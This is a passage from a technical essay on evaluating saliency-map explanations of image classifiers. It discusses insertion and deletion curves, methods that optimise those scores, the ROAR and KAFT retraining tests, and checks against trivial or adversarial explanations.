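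Turning a path into a heat map and back can lose information, because the test uses only the ranking. The uniform fade in an earlier example scored 0.63. Its heat map has the same value everywhere, so sorting it puts the regions in an arbitrary order, and the average score over all 24 orders is 0.586. The insertion score of a heat map therefore doesn't measure the soft path it came from.

This conversion also limits what the benchmark can show about the path conditions, because the evaluator applies all three to every method, including those that don't enforce them. An attribution method that doesn't specify a speed gets a constant one, and adding up separate masks that aren't nested gives them a single order. Gupta and colleagues count the fixed sizes as an advantage of the test, since all methods are then compared at the same sparsity.

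### Winning by construction

If the benchmark is the retaining score, a method that maximises that score should do best on it. The strong insertion results of *Saliency as a Schedule* and TRACE are largely of this kind, so they show that the search works but not that the score is worth maximising.

Møller and colleagues accept this openly, as their title suggests: someone who believes that the curves measure faithfulness should optimise them. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to produce heat maps for a classifier that stays fixed. Each training step works like this:

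1. The second network produces a map for a training image.
2. The program draws a random number k, adds random noise to the map, and keeps the k pixels that now rank highest.
3. It runs the classifier on the masked image and rewards the second network if the output resembles the original output.

Every k is equally likely, so the average reward approximates the insertion score, and the noise lets gradients pass through the choice of pixels. Once trained, the second network produces a map for a new image in one pass, which takes much less computation than a separate search. Møller and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no earlier method optimised the curves directly, but the 2022 retaining score and the 2024 schedule did essentially this for one image at a time.

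The researchers also prove that maximising the area finds the best set of every size, provided that these sets nest, which they don't in our example. The measures that Ra-NEM doesn't optimise are more useful as evidence. It did well on a measure of how much the map changes when the image changes slightly, and its maps changed, as they should, when the researchers randomised the classifier's parameters.

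A method can also get the highest insertion scores with maps that misrepresent the classifier. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) deliberately built such a method, called EQO. It finds a mask that keeps a small share of the image, then a larger mask that may only add to the first, and so on. A penalty holds each mask to its prescribed area. The resulting sequence is close to an ablation path because it is monotone by construction and the penalty approximately enforces constant speed. EQO had the highest insertion scores on all the networks they tested, but its maps were noisy and fragmented. It could even make a vision transformer predict the target class from a completely black image, where only the pattern of masking could supply the evidence.

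To find out whether such masks work through the features that the classifier originally used, Zhang and McMillan intervene inside the network. On the untouched image they switch off channels in a late layer, always choosing the one whose loss hurts the class most, until the class probability has fallen below half. They keep these channels switched off and repeat the insertion test. The ratio

ρ = insertion score with the channels off / insertion score with the channels on

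shows how much of the score survives. For EQO it was about 0.79 to 0.82 in their main tests. Most of its insertion score therefore didn't depend on the channels that had supported the original prediction, an effect they call pathway rerouting.

The remedy, ClipGrad, discards any part of an update that would push an internal activation further from its value on the original image. One variant does this in both directions, while a milder one only stops inactive units from switching on. Both reduced the rerouting and made the maps more coherent. The stricter variant lost more of the gain in insertion score, so ranking by that score alone would favour the worse explanation.

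EQO is stronger evidence against the benchmark than circularity alone, because it shows that optimizing the score hard enough can make the explanation worse. Circularity means only that a winning score proves little. The EQO result fits what Sagemüller and Verdier saw when they searched for paths without smoothing. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) cites a similar warning from Wang and Wang (2024), who optimized the test outcome directly and obtained removal sequences that no longer reflected the model's behaviour.

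### Masked images unlike the training data

A classifier usually hasn't seen images that are half blurred or half black, so its score on such an image may fall only because the image is strange. A deletion curve can't distinguish this drop from one caused by lost evidence. Picard and colleagues found that baselines that remove information well also push images away from the training data faster, so choosing a better baseline helps less than we might hope. Filling the gaps with a generative model didn't solve the problem in their tests.

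The insertion test is also biased. It starts from the baseline image, which is already unlike the training data, so it favours maps that return the classifier to familiar images in as few steps as possible. This is different from finding the evidence, though maps that do one may also do the other. The bias could explain why insertion scores depended much less on the choice of baseline than deletion scores did.

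*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) concludes from a related argument that deletion is the better test. Deletion begins at the real image, and a good map makes the score drop while most of the image is still intact. Insertion begins at an arbitrary image and favours spread-out maps, because these add secondary evidence from many places. However, Chang and colleagues preferred preservation because a quick drop is also easy to produce by accident, so I would not rely on either curve alone.

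*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, lists smaller choices that also matter: the size of the pixel groups, the replacement values, and whether the test follows the predicted class or the correct one. The last choice changes the purpose of the test. If a classifier labels a healthy scan "tumour", a curve for "tumour" can show what caused the error, while a curve for "healthy" measures evidence for the correct class that was too weak to change the prediction.

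### Removing pixels and retraining

In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", to deal with the unfamiliar images that masking creates. It masks the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest in every image of the data set, trains a new classifier on the masked images, and measures its accuracy. Because the new classifier was trained on masked images, a large loss of accuracy should mean that the map found the important pixels. By this standard, many popular saliency methods did no better than a random choice of pixels.

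Cai and colleagues reproduced this result but dispute what it means. When they removed 90% of the pixels, the plain gradient, a smoothed version of it and integrated gradients all did worse than random removal. They argue that ROAR requires a map to identify everything in the data that could reveal the class, while a map is supposed to show what one classifier used. If the original classifier ignored a redundant clue, removing the pixels that a faithful map highlights leaves that clue in place, and the retrained classifier learns it.

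Pixels with negative attributions make this worse. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attributions first, so those with negative attributions stay in the image until the end, even though they can belong to the object. Suppose part of a kite raises the raw output for "kite" by 1 and the output for "parachute" by 2. If these were the only two classes and their outputs started equal, the probability of "kite" would fall from 0.5 to 0.27, and that part would get a negative attribution although it supports "kite". Cai and colleagues show a photograph of a kite in which the remaining pixels with negative attributions still reveal the object after 90% of the pixels are removed.

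The objection also applies to retaining paths, because they remove opposing evidence early and therefore rank it lowest. In the four-region example, ROAR at 50% would remove B and C and leave the hindquarters and the furniture. A classifier retrained on many such images could learn to recognise dogs by their hindquarters. The map would then score poorly, even though BC was the best pair for the original classifier.

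Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-ranked pixels instead and judging a map by how much accuracy remains. Their preferred version, KAFT-C, retrains only the last layer to save time and stay closer to the original classifier. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the epochs, it is about 100 times faster than full retraining. A companion test removes pixels by the absolute size of their attribution, and the area between the two accuracy curves gives each method a single score.

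On ImageNet with ResNet50, this number was 2.84 for the plain gradient, 21.50 for integrated gradients and 30.07 for a smoothed version of integrated gradients. On a transformer called SwinT, integrated gradients fell to 3.31, while the smoothed version was nearly unchanged at 30.05.

Their diagnosis of ROAR seems right to me, but their case for the new tests is weaker. They expected integrated gradients to beat the smoothed gradient, and the smoothed gradient to beat the plain one, and they treat matching results on small data sets as evidence that the tests work. If we trust the tests because they confirm the expected ranking, we can't also use them as independent proof of that ranking. The tests also fill removed pixels with the baseline that integrated gradients uses, which may favour that method over the other two.

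Neither version is obviously suited to ablation paths yet. Cai and colleagues tested gradient-based methods, and retraining requires a map for every training image. At about 1,000 evaluations per path, computing maps for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take more than a billion evaluations, and even a tenth of the images would take about 128 million.

### Which test catches a trivial explanation?

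None of the more sophisticated tests above automatically rejects the untouched image. For example, an explanation that keeps the whole image at every moment would pass Zhang and McMillan's intervention, because switching off the chosen channels cuts the class probability below half by design, so ρ is below 0.5.

The soundness test from Gupta and colleagues has the same gap. For each label they compare g, the insertion score of the map made for that label, with f, the label's probability on the full image. Leaving out two small thresholds, the scores are

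completeness = min(g/f, 1) and soundness = min(f/g, 1)

In one photograph, the classifier gives "desk" a probability of 0.67. Three maps have insertion scores of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.43, and completeness scores of 0.97, 1 and 0.64, respectively. The mask that made the classifier label a bird "frog" has a soundness near zero. But if an explanation keeps the whole image, g equals f for every label, and completeness and soundness are both 1.

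An insertion test detects the trivial explanation because it adds the same share of the image at each step for every explanation. A map that marks everything equally then does no better than a random order. In the four-region example, it scores 0.586 on average, compared with 0.7375 for the best order.

The test has to include the random order because every method can get a high raw score. For example, randomly scattered pixels did almost as well as those that SEAMS chose. For smooth masks, a fairer control is a random order of patches about as large as the mask's features.

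A path that beats random orders can't be the trivial explanation, but it could still be the adversarial one, so it must also pass the soundness test. Gupta and colleagues found that smoothness penalties and coarse masks improve soundness, which justifies the smoothing step in a path search regardless of how natural the masks look. A path that passes both tests is not trivial in any sense used so far, though it may still be incomplete.

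None of these benchmark results isolates the effect of a single path condition. The pointing game compared whole methods, which differ in their scores, smoothing and search as well as in their conditions. The difference between 30.2% and 48.3% came from changing the score while all three conditions were kept. Zhang and McMillan report that nested masks did better than penalising the area directly, which comes closest to isolating one condition. But a nested sequence also covers several sizes, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from the nesting. Measuring that would require running the same search twice at the same sizes, once with the masks nested and once with each mask free, and comparing the masks before sorting them into a single heat map.
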